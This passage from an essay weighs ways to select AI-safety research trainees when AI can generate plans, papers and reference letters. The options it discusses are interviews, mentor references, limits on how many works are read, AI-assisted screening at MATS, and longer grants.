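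Plans are also easy to write with AI, perhaps easier than results. A model can generate a plan that names a danger, links it to a project and lists the risks in the order that earns the most marks. Trainees who know which arguments convince the reviewers would have an advantage, and those with unusual ideas might lose marks. Reviewers could ask trainees to defend their plans in person, but that would take much more time than marking a document.

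### Asking trainees about their work

A short conversation can reveal whether someone understands what they published. An interviewer might ask why the team chose one comparison over another, which experiments failed, or what result would have changed their minds. In a 2026 statement that Fortnow quotes, a group of theoretical computer scientists recommended this kind of scrutiny to hiring committees. They suggested a "chalk talk", in which candidates explain their work at a board, or longer interviews with more mathematics.

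Questioning trainees could reduce the benefit of posting early. In the timing example, a hasty post stopped helping a trainee once there was a 60% chance that someone would expose its flaw before the decision. If forum readers expose 20% of flaws in time and an interviewer finds half of the rest, the total reaches 60%. The interviewer would need to know the subject well, count a flaw against a trainee who had claimed too much, and give credit to one who had already pointed it out.

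There is less reason to think that interviews predict future research. At the University of North Carolina, scores from half-hour faculty interviews did not predict how many papers PhD students would publish. But those interviewers were trying to judge general promise. Checking whether an applicant understands a particular experiment is easier, and an interviewer might do it well even without being able to predict the applicant's future research.

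The main drawback of interviews is the expert time they take. Spending half an hour with each of the 804 applicants who reached MATS mentors for summer 2026 would take about 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work. Interviewing only the 189 whom mentors ranked would take less than 100 hours, but it wouldn't help applicants whom mentors had already passed over because of a thin record.

Fortnow suggests that an AI interviewer could test how well candidates understand their research and what they contributed to it, but expects departments to be uneasy about the idea. During a video call, candidates could read AI-suggested answers from a second screen. Face-to-face interviews make this harder but exclude people who can't travel. Any live interview also favours confident speakers and people fluent in English, so an interviewer might let candidates see the topics beforehand or answer some questions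 in writing on the spot.

### References from mentors

A mentor who has watched a trainee for three months can include details in a reference that AI can't easily fake, such as whether the trainee noticed an odd result and went back to check it. Alignment employers already trust such references more than publications. References were also the only part of the North Carolina applications described earlier that helped predict which students would publish.

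However, written letters are becoming less useful. Fortnow says computer scientists tend to write the most positive letter they can without lying, so a reader has to infer what the writer really thinks. Many letters now seem to be AI-generated, which makes this harder. One reader of Fortnow's article would ignore such a letter, assuming its author did not think the candidate was worth the effort. That would be unfair to a candidate whose mentor was just busy or not confident in English.

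Mentors may have reasons to mislead. In Wang's model, a professor may praise a weak assistant to improve the lab's record of PhD places, or give a strong one a lukewarm letter to keep them for another year. Professors stay honest only if they value their reputation more than what they would gain from misleading. Reputation works best as a check when the same mentor recommends people to the same employers year after year. A selector can also call the mentor and ask how the trainee compares with previous ones, since it is harder to be vague about whether someone was in the top two of the last ten.

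If trainees knew that references would decide their next step, they would have less reason to post early and more reason to impress their mentor. That would make them more careful if the mentor checks the raw results, but it might make them less careful if the mentor wants a paper by the end of the programme.

Relying on references would most harm people without a mentor, including most of the roughly 2,000 applicants MATS turned down for summer 2026. It would also make applicants compete harder for places on programmes, since programmes are where trainees get references. If programmes still read public records, some of the pressure to post early would move to the months before the application deadline.

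### Reading only a few works

The theoretical computer scientists' statement also recommends that hiring committees consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. A fourth recent paper would then help an applicant only if it were better than one of the other three.

Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, says that the main German and Dutch research funders already judge applicants' records on the few publications they attach, while the European Research Council allows up to ten. Huiberts argues that because committees read the attached papers, researchers in such a system have no reason to rush out weak AI-generated papers to claim an idea, even if they fear a rival will publish first.

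Huiberts publishes about one paper a year and has found stable work. But this is weak evidence, because people who published slowly and failed to get jobs are less likely to write about it. Every hiring committee Huiberts has sat on asked for three papers, but only one or two of the employers Huiberts applied to did, so a researcher who doesn't know which selectors count papers still has some reason to write more.

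For trainees, a limit of three posts may be too high to matter. Someone with no public work would gain as much from a hasty first post as before, and the limit would mainly stop people adding a fourth or fifth. A limit of one would affect trainees much sooner, because anyone with one careful post would gain nothing from a quick second one. Even then, a trainee with no posts would prefer a hasty one to none, unless the selector also accepted a private draft or a work test.

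The rule is fairly good for outsiders, who may have had time for only one good project. It would still reward people with well-known co-authors, and an applicant could choose three papers that AI had mostly written. It also works only if selectors do the reading. Fortnow, who asked each applicant for a single paper when running a department, was "not sure it always got read". Spending half an hour on each of three works from every one of the 189 applicants whom MATS mentors ranked would take about seven weeks of full-time work.

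AI could do some of this reading. Fortnow thinks it would read applications more thoroughly than academics do, particularly applications from less familiar universities. At MATS, a language model recommended which applicants each mentor should consider. Mentors almost never ranked applicants it had advised rejecting, but they ranked only about 3% of those it had recommended. This suggests that a model can help shorten the list but can't make the final choice. Applicants might also learn to write for the model, as some academics already write to please referees.

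### Longer grants

Funders could instead support a person for a year or two without requiring them to complete a particular project. A trainee with that support could spend a month repeating an experiment without worrying about the next application. The researcher quoted earlier blamed short grants for how long it took them to stop chasing papers. In the timing example, waiting also became the better choice when the selector allowed enough time for checks and the result was likely to survive them.

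Longer grants would fund fewer people, since the money that pays 40 people for six months would pay only ten for two years. Funders would learn about fewer newcomers, and a bad choice would cost four times as much. Some recipients would also lose focus without a deadline, and a funder might not find out for a long time.

Longer grants could increase the pressure to post before applying. In the write-up example, looking strong was worth five weeks of work. If a grant four times as long made it worth 20 weeks, a weak trainee would be willing to spend eight weeks on a careful write-up. Careful write-ups would then no longer distinguish strong trainees from weak ones, even without AI. A funder offering longer grants would therefore need better evidence about applicants, such as a work test followed by questions from an expert.

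A funder could start with a short grant and decide on a longer one after a year, once other researchers have had time to repeat the work. The trainee would still feel some pressure during that year, but would have much longer to correct mistakes than in a ten-week programme. Some selectors cannot wait that long. Fortnow points out that companies can delay hiring until they understand how AI will change the work, while university departments tend to fill a post immediately because they may lose it the next year. A programme with a fixed start date has the same difficulty, since an applicant it cannot judge by then has to wait for the next cohort.
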